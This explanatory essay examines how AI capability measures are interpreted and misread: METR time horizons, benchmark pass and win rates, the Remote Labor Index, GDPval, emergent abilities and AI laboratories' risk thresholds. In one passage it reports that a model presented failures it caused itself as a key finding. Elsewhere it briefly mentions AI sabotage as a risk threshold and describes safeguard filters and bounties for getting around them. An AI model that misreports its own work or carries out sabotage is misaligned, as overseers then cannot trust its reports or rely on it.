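Two models can have the same 50% horizon and be useful for different things. The table compares Opus 4.6 with an imaginary model that has the same 50% horizon of twelve hours but a steeper curve, with an 80% horizon of six hours.

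| Length of task for a person | Opus 4.6 | Imaginary model with a steeper curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 81% | 99% |
| 4 hours | 66% | 90% |
| 8 hours | 56% | 69% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 24 hours | 40% | 20% |
| 40 hours | 33% | 8% |

Although the two models have the same 50% horizon, they would suit different work. The imaginary model would be the better assistant for an afternoon's work, while Opus 4.6 would be the better choice for a week-long problem where a single success in several attempts is valuable and a computer can check the answer.

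The steepness also determines whether progress feels sudden or gradual. Suppose that horizons keep doubling every 131 days, METR's estimate for the period since 2023, and that the curve keeps its shape. Success on eight-hour tasks then takes almost four years (nearly eleven doublings) to rise from 10% to 90% with the shallow curve, and about 14 months (just over three doublings) with the steep one. An employer would have far less time to adapt in the second case, even though the trend in horizons is the same.

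Progress on a single task can be abrupt even when the curve is shallow, because the curve averages over many tasks. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 failed every time on one machine-learning research task in METR's collection, while its successor, Opus 4.6, succeeded every time.

Because METR fits one curve to a model's results on tasks of all lengths, failures on very short tasks can raise the 50% horizon. METR changed Opus 4.6's record so that it succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, and left its other results as they were. The 50% horizon fell from twelve hours to nine, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours. Judged by the 50% horizon alone, the model would seem to have got worse. The real model had occasionally failed very easy tasks, and fitting those failures required a shallow curve, which also raised its estimated success rate on long tasks. Removing the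 failures allowed a steeper curve.

### An uncertain number on a steadier trend

A shallow curve also makes the 50% horizon hard to measure. If Opus 4.6 really succeeds on 55% of twelve-hour tasks rather than 50%, its horizon is about 17 hours. With the steeper curve in the table, the same error would raise the horizon to only a little over 13 hours.

METR's margins of error are wide. Its first estimate for Opus 4.5 was 4 hours and 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour and 49 minutes to 20 hours and 25 minutes. Kwa wrote of having "no idea" whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. METR's larger collection of tasks narrowed the interval and changed some estimates considerably. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while that of a GPT-4 model from November 2023 fell by 57%. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, its estimate for Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to 7 hours and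 11 minutes, largely because this removed a handful of research tasks on which the model had done unusually well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on any of those tasks.

Kwa replies to such doubts that the paper's main result was how fast horizons grow, not the exact horizon of any one model. Many errors cancel out in a growth rate. If METR overestimated the length of every task by 50%, every horizon would be 50% too long, but the time between doublings would stay the same. Even an error that affects only long tasks has a limited effect on a growth rate measured over a long period. Growth by a factor of 10,000, roughly the range of METR's task lengths, takes about 13 doublings. If the longest tasks were really half as long as METR thinks, it would be about 12.

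*Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an independent reanalysis, also found that the doubling time was far more stable than the horizons themselves. It allowed for uncertainty in the human working times, including attempts in which people failed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Counting the failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error in those times as large as the typical difference between one person and another would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

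The growth rate is less certain over short periods, which people cite when they say progress is speeding up. When METR adopted a new collection of tasks, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the models were mostly the same. Kwa's colleague Tom Cunningham has pointed out that most of the longer tasks have estimated lengths rather than measured human times, so a consistent error in the estimates could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. There could also be a bias if METR gave the harder tasks to more capable people, but ErnestScribbler could not test this.

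### Longer tasks and weaker judgment

By May 2026 the tasks were becoming too easy for the best models, and METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) extended the measurements with new, harder tasks. It reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

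*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) covered the update for the news site Paktechstan. Its headline and opening paragraph give no success rate, so a reader could easily think the models finish such work dependably, though nobody is on record drawing that conclusion from the article. A model with a 27-hour horizon would complete about 44% of 40-hour tasks if its success curve is as shallow as Opus 4.6's.

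METR also tried tasks that call for judgment, where models did worse. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a November article in *MIT Technology Review*, describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than humans. The 27-hour horizon applies only to work that a computer can mark, and the magazine identified the central question as how far progress on such work carries over to work where success is harder to measure. Developers can train a model by trial and error on a coding problem with a definite answer, but training one that way to choose a new direction for research is much harder.

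### Horizons inside OpenAI and Google

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026), appeared the day after METR's update and compared benchmark horizons with figures from real work inside OpenAI and Google. Naam put the benchmark horizon for 80% success at 26.7 hours on 1 September, 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Naam concluded that charts like METR's are badly misleading about what AI can do now and how fast it is improving.

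Unlike many headlines, the comparison uses one success rate throughout. But Naam reconstructed the 26.7 hours from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, so it is not a METR measurement. The figure also describes the best models overall rather than those that OpenAI and Google staff were using. When Naam matched the models on both sides, the ratios fell to 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google.

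Even those ratios may be too high. METR's November figure of 27 hours was a 50% horizon, but Naam's reconstruction gives an 80% horizon of almost the same length for September. If a model's success curve had the same shape as Opus 4.6's, a 50% horizon of 27 hours would mean an 80% horizon of only about 2.6 hours, which is 13 times OpenAI's 12 minutes.

Comparing the horizons at 50% gives a similar result. Naam's OpenAI data come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports from the company's figures that its agents completed 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours. Together with an 80% horizon of 12 minutes, this suggests a 50% horizon of slightly more than two hours, about a twelfth of METR's 27 hours. These rough calculations mix different models and tasks, but they suggest a gap of around ten times rather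 than a hundred.

That gap is still large, and much of it probably comes from the difference between test tasks and everyday work. METR's tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, and METR has found that models do worse on messier ones. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed on 75% of complex programming tasks for the software that runs its models, so an overall horizon depends heavily on which tasks staff assign.

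Some requests inside a company may also be impossible for anyone, an objection Naam lists among the responses to the article. On a curve like Opus 4.6's, if a tenth of all requests were impossible, the 80% horizon would shrink to about a third of its length. If more than a fifth were impossible, the model would have no 80% horizon, however capable it was at everything else.

Naam's claim about growth is a more serious challenge to METR than the size of the gap, because a constant gap would leave the doubling time unchanged. OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. But at METR's latest rate, the horizon would double only slightly more than once in four months. With a shallow curve, one doubling raises success on tasks of a given length from 80% to 86%, and a small change in the mix of work could easily hide that rise.

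## Benchmark pass rates and win rates

METR's curve converts a model's passes and failures into hours of human work. Most benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing AI systems, report the passes directly. A *pass rate* is the share of tasks or attempts that meet a pass mark. A *win rate* is the share of head-to-head comparisons in which the judges prefer one system. Neither shows by how much a system passed or won, so a superb answer and a barely acceptable one each count as one pass.

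A pass rate can also rise a lot without the successful answers getting any better. *Fable 5.2 vs Fable 5.1* (Sobel, 2026) reports results from a coding benchmark run by the data company Snorkel AI. Claude Fable 5.1 passed 53% of the time on a first attempt and its successor passed 71%, while one type of mid-run breakdown nearly disappeared. Suppose a model writes acceptable code in 71% of the runs it finishes, but a quarter of its runs break down. It will pass about 53% of the time, and fixing the breakdowns alone would raise that to 71%. Breakdowns may not explain the whole rise in Snorkel's results. The benchmark has only 26 tasks, so the rise of 18 percentage points is equivalent to about five tasks.

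### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, tests models on the work its own staff do. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (November 2026) reported that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Their average grades still differed widely, with Fable 5.2 at 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 65%.

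The grades come from a rubric, a checklist of what a human employee would have to get right. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that, in an earlier round in October, a score of 65% meant that the work met 65% of the items, and 100% meant that Epoch could safely hand the task over to AI. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the October round had 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and research on data centres. Each model had roughly the information a new employee would get, its own workspace and Google account, and one attempt without human help.

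The zero means somebody at Epoch would have had to correct or redo every piece of work, but it doesn't show how much correction was needed. The averages are more informative here, since GPT-6.2 Astra missed about twice as many items as Fable 5.2 (35% against 18%).

The October scores still do not show that Fable 5.2 is 82% of the way to replacing Epoch's staff. Hong and colleagues warn against reading them this way, because models may be passing the easier items. One missed item can also undermine the rest. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on the length of other models' output that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A colleague who fixed the limit would have had to rerun the experiment and rewrite the conclusions.

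In October, the best two models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, had each averaged 65%. If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's model improved by 17 points in about a month and OpenAI's did not improve, though neither passed a task in either round. Epoch's index of benchmark results does not show the difference either. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 on that index, and GPT-6.2 Astra is roughly level.

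The zero pass rate also depends on Epoch's pass mark and choice of tasks. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre, so the same work would have passed under a lower pass mark. Epoch had also removed a basic chart-making task from the October round because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If a test drops the tasks models can do, its pass rates will stay low however many tasks machines take over from people.

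### The Remote Labor Index: from 2.5% to 41.3%

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a second test of real work, has produced a much more dramatic number. It contains 240 freelance projects, from animation and architecture to data analysis. Most came from professionals on Upwork, who supplied the client's brief, the input files, their finished work, and a record of how long the work took and what it cost.

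Three human evaluators independently compare the AI's work on each project with the professional's and give it one of three grades, and the majority decides. The lowest grade means that a reasonable client would not accept the AI's work. The middle grade means that a client would accept it and that it satisfies the brief as well as the professional's work does. The highest grade means that it is better than the professional's. The headline figure, the *automation rate*, is the share of projects that receive the middle or highest grade, so it does not separate equally good work from better work.

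In October 2025, the best system, an agent called Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or about six projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* (2026) gives 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

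Part of this rise comes from better test conditions. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports a limit of $30 per project in the original tests. By the time Fable 5 was tested, each model had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second AI agent that criticised its drafts. The budget per project was $150 for Fable 5 and $50 for the other models. Nobody has published how much Manus's score would have risen under the same conditions.

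A sixteenfold rise in the pass rate also doesn't mean the work became sixteen times better. If the quality of a model's work follows a bell curve with a constant spread, going from 2.5% to 41.3% takes an improvement of about 1.7 standard deviations. A second improvement of that size would raise the rate to about 94%, a little more than double the 41.3%.

Sampling error is smaller than these changes but large enough to affect close rankings. Scale Labs publishes no confidence interval for the automation rate. If the projects were a random sample of similar work, the 41.3% would have a margin of error of about 6 percentage points.

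### What 41% of the projects is worth

A rate of 41.3% is about 99 of the 240 projects, which vary widely in price. The median price was $200 and the mean $632.60. Neurohive's *Remote Labor Index* gives a range from $9 to $22,500 and describes the distribution as close to log-normal, meaning that the logarithms of the prices follow a bell curve. With that distribution, the cheapest 99 projects would contain about 4% of the total value and the most expensive 99 about 90%, so the pass rate alone is compatible with any share between those two.

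The index has a separate measure, *dollars earned*, which is the total the professionals charged for the projects the AI passed, up to a maximum of $143,991. It also publishes an Elo score, a rating based on how often one AI's work comes closer than another's to what the client asked for. The table gives all three measures for the systems that Mazeika and colleagues tested in 2025.

| System | Automation rate | Dollars earned | Elo score (human = 1,000) |
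|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 2.5% | $1,720 | 509 |
| Grok 4 | 2.1% | $858 | 468 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.1% | $1,280 | 441 |
| GPT-5 | 1.7% | $1,180 | 436 |
| ChatGPT agent | 1.3% | $520 | 454 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.8% | $210 | 411 |

Manus passed 2.5% of the projects but earned only 1.2% of the money. GPT-5 passed fewer projects than Grok 4 but earned over a third more. ChatGPT agent passed fewer than GPT-5 or Sonnet 4.5, but its higher Elo score means its work tended to come closer to the brief. These results show that pass rate, earnings and Elo score can rank the systems differently. They are weak evidence about which system was better, because each system passed only a handful of projects and one expensive project could change the order of the earnings.

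The gap between the share of projects that models pass and the share of the total value they earn may have narrowed since. The Center for AI Safety found that newer models' pass rates stayed flat or rose slightly as projects took humans longer, unlike in METR's tests, and Neurohive reports that price and working time are strongly correlated. Models therefore no longer seem limited to small projects. But the most expensive project makes up almost 16% of the total value, so we can't calculate Fable 5.2's earnings from its 41.3% pass rate without knowing which projects it passed.

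Earnings also leave out what the AI costs. The index's fourth measure, *autoflation*, is the fall in the total cost of all the projects when each goes to the cheapest worker, human or AI, who can complete it. Neurohive puts autoflation at 4% by October 2025. That is more than Manus alone could have achieved, because the measure combines the successes of all the systems. If a model completes a $200 project at a cost of $150, the project counts in full towards the automation rate but reduces the total cost by only $50.

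The 41.3% figure also doesn't mean that AI has 41% of a professional's skill. In 2025, AI systems did well on sound effects, logos and reports, and badly on floor plans and games, so one average covers very uneven abilities. The failures varied just as widely, but each counts the same. Some systems delivered corrupted files, or eight seconds of video when the client had asked for eight minutes. Fable 5's redesign of an engagement ring also counted as a failure. It was far better than what earlier models had produced, but the prongs that held the stone looked amateurish.

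A low pass rate doesn't show how far the failures were from passing, though some people have read it that way. Mazeika and colleagues wrote that the 2.5% showed most valuable remote work to be "far beyond" the systems' capabilities. Jason Hausenloy, one of the researchers, said in The Washington Post (2026) that models were "not close" to automating real jobs. But the pass rate would have been 2.5% even if every failure had been a near miss. The researchers did have better evidence. Evaluators had described many of the failures as incomplete or plainly poor work, and every Elo score was far below the human baseline. The later jump to 41.3% doesn't prove that the 2025 failures were close to passing, because the models and their tools both changed.

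The Decoder's headline *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* overstates the result by presenting a share of the index's projects as a share of freelance work in general. The projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories, and the researchers excluded work that requires talking to clients or belonging to a team. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us* argues more broadly that even high scores on such tests would not imply that AI could automate whole professions.

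### Moving the pass mark

A pass rate depends on what counts as good enough, and small differences in that standard can change the rate a lot. The Center for AI Safety tried to replace its human evaluators with an AI judge. The researchers set the judge's threshold so that it passed about 3% of the work of four earlier models, as humans had. On newer models, the judge passed far too many projects. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, while human evaluators passed 6.3% and 8.3%. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order.

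The Center explains that judging such work requires opening the files in professional software and inspecting them, which AI systems still do poorly. For example, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom that it had made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and untextured, which only someone who opened the model would notice. Epoch's November test suggests another problem with AI judges, because the models preferred their own output to better human work.

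Human evaluators for the Remote Labor Index agreed with one another 94.4% of the time in 2025. Such high agreement is unsurprising when evaluators reject nearly all the work. Agreement will probably fall as more of the work becomes borderline, and Mazeika and colleagues expect it to fall as the work becomes more complex.

A low pass mark can make a pass rate look more useful than it is. The blog post *Rising Tides* criticises a study of workplace tasks in which evaluators scored AI output from 1 to 9, with 7 ("minimally sufficient without edits") or higher counted as a success. The post, which credits the objection to Claude, argues that a legal brief that scores 7 saves no time if a lawyer has to verify every line. The objection is fair for legal briefs, but a 7 may be good enough for a first draft of a newsletter, so it would help to know how many outputs scored 7, 8 and 9.

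### Ten steps that must all be right

An earlier dispute about whether AI abilities appear suddenly also centred on pass marks. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which small language models scored no better than chance and models above a certain size did much better. They called these abilities emergent and noted that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller models. If dangerous abilities can also appear without warning, testing current models gives little protection against future ones.

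Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps came from how the tasks were scored. Suppose a task has ten steps and a model gets each one right independently with probability p. If the answer counts only when all ten steps are right, the pass rate is p¹⁰.

| Accuracy on each step | Average number of steps right | Pass rate |
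|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 8 | 11% |
| 90% | 9 | 35% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 90% |

Suppose a model passes a task only if it gets ten independent steps right. Raising its accuracy on each step from 50% to 80% adds only 11 percentage points to its pass rate, while raising it from 80% to 95%, half as large an improvement, adds 49. A chart of pass rates would show almost no progress for a long time and then a sharp rise, even if accuracy on each step had risen steadily.

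Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on arithmetic with OpenAI's GPT-3 models. Larger models seemed to acquire the skill abruptly when only a completely correct answer counted, but the same answers showed gradual improvement when the score depended on how many symbols were wrong. They also found that over 92% of the apparent jumps in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, occurred under two scoring rules that gave no partial credit. They produced similar jumps in image-recognition models, where nobody had reported any, by choosing an all-or-nothing score.

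Wei answered that many tasks need an exact answer. A sum with one wrong digit is wrong, and a bank transfer with nine correct digits out of ten goes to the wrong account. In such cases, a jump in the pass rate makes the model much more useful, even if its accuracy on each step improves gradually. Schaeffer and colleagues have the stronger argument about forecasting, because someone who measures accuracy on each step can predict the jump. Wei's point holds for the consequences, because a customer who needs all ten steps done correctly gets almost nothing from a model with 50% accuracy on each step but a mostly reliable tool at 95%.

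Epoch's rubric has some of the same structure, because a task is ready for automation only when the work meets every item. If a rubric had ten independent items, an average score of 65% would imply a pass rate of about 1%, and 82% would imply about 14%. These figures are only a rough guide, because real rubric items differ in difficulty and mistakes tend to cluster. If they are roughly right, improving from 82% to 95% could matter far more to an employer than improving from 65% to 82%. The importance of getting every step right also depends on the workplace. If a colleague can spot and repair a faulty step in a minute, work with nine of ten steps correct is worth nearly as much as work with no mistakes.

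### Elo ratings and narrow wins

Win rates avoid a fixed pass mark, since each system only has to beat another one. Arena, one of the best-known leaderboards for chatbots, works this way. As Sacra's *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs* describes it, a user types a request, two anonymous models answer side by side, and the user votes for one. Arena turns the votes into ratings similar to the Elo ratings of chess players. If one system's rating is d points above another's, its expected share of wins is

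P(win) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 100 points means winning 64% of comparisons, and a lead of 400 means winning 91%. A lead of 20 points, which may be enough to move a model up a leaderboard, means winning only 53%. Adding 500 points to every rating wouldn't change these predictions, so a model rated 1,500 isn't 50% better than one rated 1,000.

In the Remote Labor Index, Manus was 98 points ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro, almost exactly the 100-point case, so the formula predicts that evaluators would put its work closer to the brief in about 64% of comparisons. But clients would have rejected nearly all the work from both systems. The formula is less accurate for comparisons with humans. Manus was 491 points below the human baseline, which implies a success rate of 5.6%, more than twice the rate the evaluators found. A system's single rating often can't fit its results against every opponent.

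Win rates are most misleading when a system's wins and losses differ in size. Suppose two systems summarise contracts, and a lawyer marks each summary out of 100. One system always scores 70. The other scores slightly higher nine times out of ten and badly the tenth time, so its win rate is 90% even if its average score is lower.

| | Steady system | Erratic system |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 70 every time | 71 in 90% of cases, 50 in 10% |
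| Share of wins | 10% | 90% |
| Elo lead | none | 382 points |
| Average score | 70 | 68.9 |

The erratic system wins 90% of the comparisons and would be far ahead on a leaderboard, but it is worse on average because it wins by one point and loses by twenty. A law firm should prefer it if the bad summaries are easy to spot, because the firm can rewrite those and keep the small advantage on the rest. If the bad summaries look just like the good ones, the steady system is safer. As in the experiments with wines and hotels, people who saw only the 90% win rate would probably expect a large advantage.

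### GDPval and the size of a loss

OpenAI's GDPval compares AI with professionals in 44 occupations across nine major sectors of the American economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience created the tasks from their own work. Other experts compare the AI's work with a human's, without knowing which is which, and choose the better one or declare a tie. When OpenAI introduced the test in September 2025, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied in just under 48% of comparisons. OpenAI concluded that the quality of the best models' work was approaching that of experts.

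Half is a natural mark for parity, so a model that wins or ties in close to half of its comparisons is clearly competitive. But the rate doesn't measure how bad the model's work is when it loses. It would be the same if the model had tied in 48% of cases and its work had been dreadful in the rest. Counting each tie as half a win, as chess does, would give a lower number from the same judgments, and the gap would grow with the number of ties.

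OpenAI had experts grade the severity of GPT-5's failures. They most often judged the work acceptable but subpar, and they classed about 3% of the failures as catastrophic, meaning the work could do serious harm if someone used it. A firm might accept a model that loses narrowly but refuse one that occasionally gives a customer dangerous advice, even if both had the same win rate.

Evaluators found GPT-5's work at least as good as a professional's on about 39% of GDPval tasks and 1.7% of Remote Labor Index projects, in results that date from within weeks of each other. The difference comes mostly from the tasks. GDPval's are shorter and lean towards documents, spreadsheets and presentations, while many of the index's projects require 3D models, video or interactive software. Because the rate depends so much on the tasks, it can't be read as the fraction of human ability that GPT-5 had reached.

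### The chance of improvement and its size

Researchers who train AI to play video games had the same problem some years earlier. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) criticised the field for ranking methods by average scores from a handful of runs. They proposed several replacements, including the *probability of improvement*, the chance that one method beats another on a randomly chosen task. This is the probability of superiority, calculated for each task and then averaged. They noted that it ignores the size of the improvement, and recommended it only alongside measures that include size.

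Two of those measures would rank the contract summary systems in opposite orders. The *interquartile mean* leaves out the best and worst quarters of the results and averages the rest, so that a few extreme scores can't decide the ranking. The erratic system scores 71 and the steady one 70, because this measure leaves out all the bad summaries. The *optimality gap* is the average shortfall below a target, with anything above the target counting as zero. If the target is 70, the erratic system has a gap of 2 points and the steady one has none.

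Agarwal and colleagues also recommended *performance profiles*, charts that show the share of runs scoring above each possible threshold. They present the same information as an exceedance table. For the contract summaries, the steady system scores above 60 every time and the erratic one does so 90% of the time. The steady system never scores above 70, while the erratic one still does 90% of the time. A law firm that knows the lowest score it can tolerate could use these figures to choose between them.

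## Capability thresholds and risk ratings at AI laboratories

In their safety policies, AI laboratories set *capability thresholds*, the levels of dangerous ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. One such ability is helping someone build a biological weapon. Tests seldom settle whether a model has reached a threshold, so laboratories have sometimes added the safeguards simply because they couldn't rule it out. Such a decision means that the laboratory considers the chance that the model has reached the threshold too high to ignore. The model may still be below the threshold, and the decision doesn't show how far above it the model would be otherwise.

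### How the policies work in 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, has four thresholds. A model reaches the first if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use known kinds of chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe. It reaches the second if a well-funded team could use it to develop new kinds of these weapons instead of having to recruit one of the few hundred leading specialists. The third covers AI systems that people rely on for sensitive work and that could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. The fourth covers automating research, particularly AI research.

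The fourth threshold comes closest to being measurable. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automated research is a plausible cause. Doubling means making two years of progress in one. For example, if better algorithms and more computing power normally multiply the effective size of models by 9 each year, they would have to multiply it by 81.

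In July, Anthropic added that the threshold is not crossed if AI speeds up research dramatically but other causes slow it down enough to keep overall progress constant. It wants the threshold to mark the start of self-reinforcing acceleration.

Anthropic's experts assess its models against these thresholds in a Risk Report every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and how to respond. The report needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that oversees the company's mission, only if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose.

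The safeguards for the first threshold include filters that block dangerous answers, special access for vetted users, and protection against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make it up. Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever its competitors did. The new policy separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic no longer commits to following those recommendations if other companies don't. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, preferred honesty about such constraints to promises that a company won't keep in practice, but left open whether the change would do good overall.

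OpenAI sorts dangerous capabilities into two levels, High and Critical. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while one with Critical capability could create unprecedented ones. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company won't release a High model until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk, and a Critical model needs safeguards even during development. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends which safeguards to use. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a further framework to show how it meets new legal requirements in California and the European Union, but kept the Preparedness Framework as its foundation.

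Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. According to a summary by ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' policies, an internal governance body has to approve a safety case before a model's broad release. A safety case is a documented argument that the model is safe enough. The 2026 revision raised the security standard for misuse risks and added a second, lower set of levels.

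### Early-warning lines

The new lower levels are early-warning lines, set below a threshold to give the laboratory time to prepare. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside summary, explains that these Tracked Capability Levels call for a proportionate assessment and response once a risk becomes significant but before it is critical. Google DeepMind (2025) says in a post updated in April 2026 that it also applies some safeguards before a model reaches a critical level.

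Anthropic's first policy required a sixfold safety buffer, measured in effective computing power, between a tested model and the capability threshold. Anthropic dropped this number in October 2024 because the science of testing was too immature to support precise buffers. The version in force in May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, instead required stronger safeguards unless Anthropic could show that a model was "sufficiently far away" from a threshold.

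A model can cross an early-warning threshold while the risk is still low. METR examined Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report with access to extensive non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed their early-warning threshold. These findings are compatible because a warning that came only once the risk was high would be too late.

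### ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). The relevant threshold was an early version of the first threshold in Anthropic's current policy, and it also covered radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) states that the company "could not rule out the need for the ASL-3 Standard" and was acting as a precaution.

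Opus 4 did clearly better than an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on some tests that stand in for weapons work. Some outside testers also found its performance qualitatively different from that of any other model they had tried. These comparisons with other models did not establish how far Opus 4 was from the threshold. Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic tested alongside it, improved less and did not come near the threshold.

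Anthropic set an upper limit by determining that Opus 4 didn't need the next level of protection, ASL-4. Based on the announcement, the model could therefore be anywhere from below the ASL-3 threshold to well above it.

Anthropic's safeguards for Opus 4 included AI filters that read requests and answers in real time and blocked a narrow range of information about biological weapons. Anthropic paid people who found reliable ways around the filters. It also described more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data could leave its systems, so that staff could detect a theft before the whole model was taken. It planned to keep testing Opus 4 and said it might remove the new protections if the tests showed that the model was below the threshold.

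### "High" capability in biology at OpenAI

OpenAI made a similar decision two months later about ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and run code for its user. A model meets OpenAI's threshold for High capability in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) states that OpenAI did not have "definitive evidence" that the system could do this, but had "chosen to take a precautionary approach". OpenAI used the same wording for GPT-5.

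The test results could have been too low or too high. OpenAI treats them as a lower bound, because better instructions or further training might bring out abilities that its testers missed. But ChatGPT agent could also look up answers online, which may have given it a higher score than it would have reached by reasoning alone.

In August 2026, OpenAI decided from preliminary results that it could not rule out Critical cyberattack capability in Astra, an unreleased model. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines that level as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given a general goal. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules.

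None of these announcements gives the probability that the model is above the threshold. To see what a precautionary rule can and can't reveal, suppose a laboratory could measure dangerous ability in points, set the threshold at 100, and added safeguards whenever the probability that a model had crossed it exceeded 5%. The figures below are invented and assume a bell curve.

| Model | Best estimate | Spread | Chance of being over the threshold | Stronger safeguards |
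|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 10 | 16% | Yes |
| B | 90 | 4 | 0.6% | No |
| C | 101 | 10 | 54% | Yes |
| D | 140 | 10 | more than 99.9% | Yes |

Models A and B have the same estimated ability, but only A gets the safeguards, because the laboratory knows less about it. Models A, C and D would all get the same announcement, although A is probably below the threshold and D is probably 40 points above it.

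### What the press made of the decisions

The clearest documented misreading is in the headline of Nolan's *Fortune* article, *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid ...* (2025). The headline presents the agent's ability to help people develop biological weapons as established, although OpenAI had only been unable to rule it out. The article also explains the High classification to mean that the model "can provide meaningful assistance" to novices. Yet it quotes OpenAI's Boaz Barak as saying that the company couldn't "say for sure" that the model could enable a novice to cause severe biological harm. Barak also called the risk "very real" and thought that, without safeguards, the agent could give advice closer to an expert's, so Nolan had good reason to report a serious concern, but not a proven ability.

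IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Classifies ChatGPT Agent as High Bio-Risk* makes two further changes. OpenAI had written that it lacked definitive evidence that the model *could* help cause severe harm. The article reports a lack of direct evidence that the model *had* enabled such harm, and adds that testing had shown it could assist non-experts. The headline also replaces high capability with high risk. Risk depends on safeguards as well as capability, so the two can differ a great deal. For example, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has much stronger protections against misuse in biology and cybersecurity so that Anthropic can offer it to everyone.

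Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) is a milder case. The headline omits the "might" in the article's first sentence.

These reports overstate how certain it was that the model had crossed the threshold, not how far past it the model was. TIME's report on Claude Opus 4 could lead a reader to overstate the distance. In it, Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said that someone could try to make "something like COVID" and that the company's modelling suggested "this might be possible". In the battery experiments, "possible" usually referred to the largest outcome on the chart, and a pandemic is an outcome of that kind. Kaplan did not say this was likely, and nobody is on record taking his remark as a forecast.

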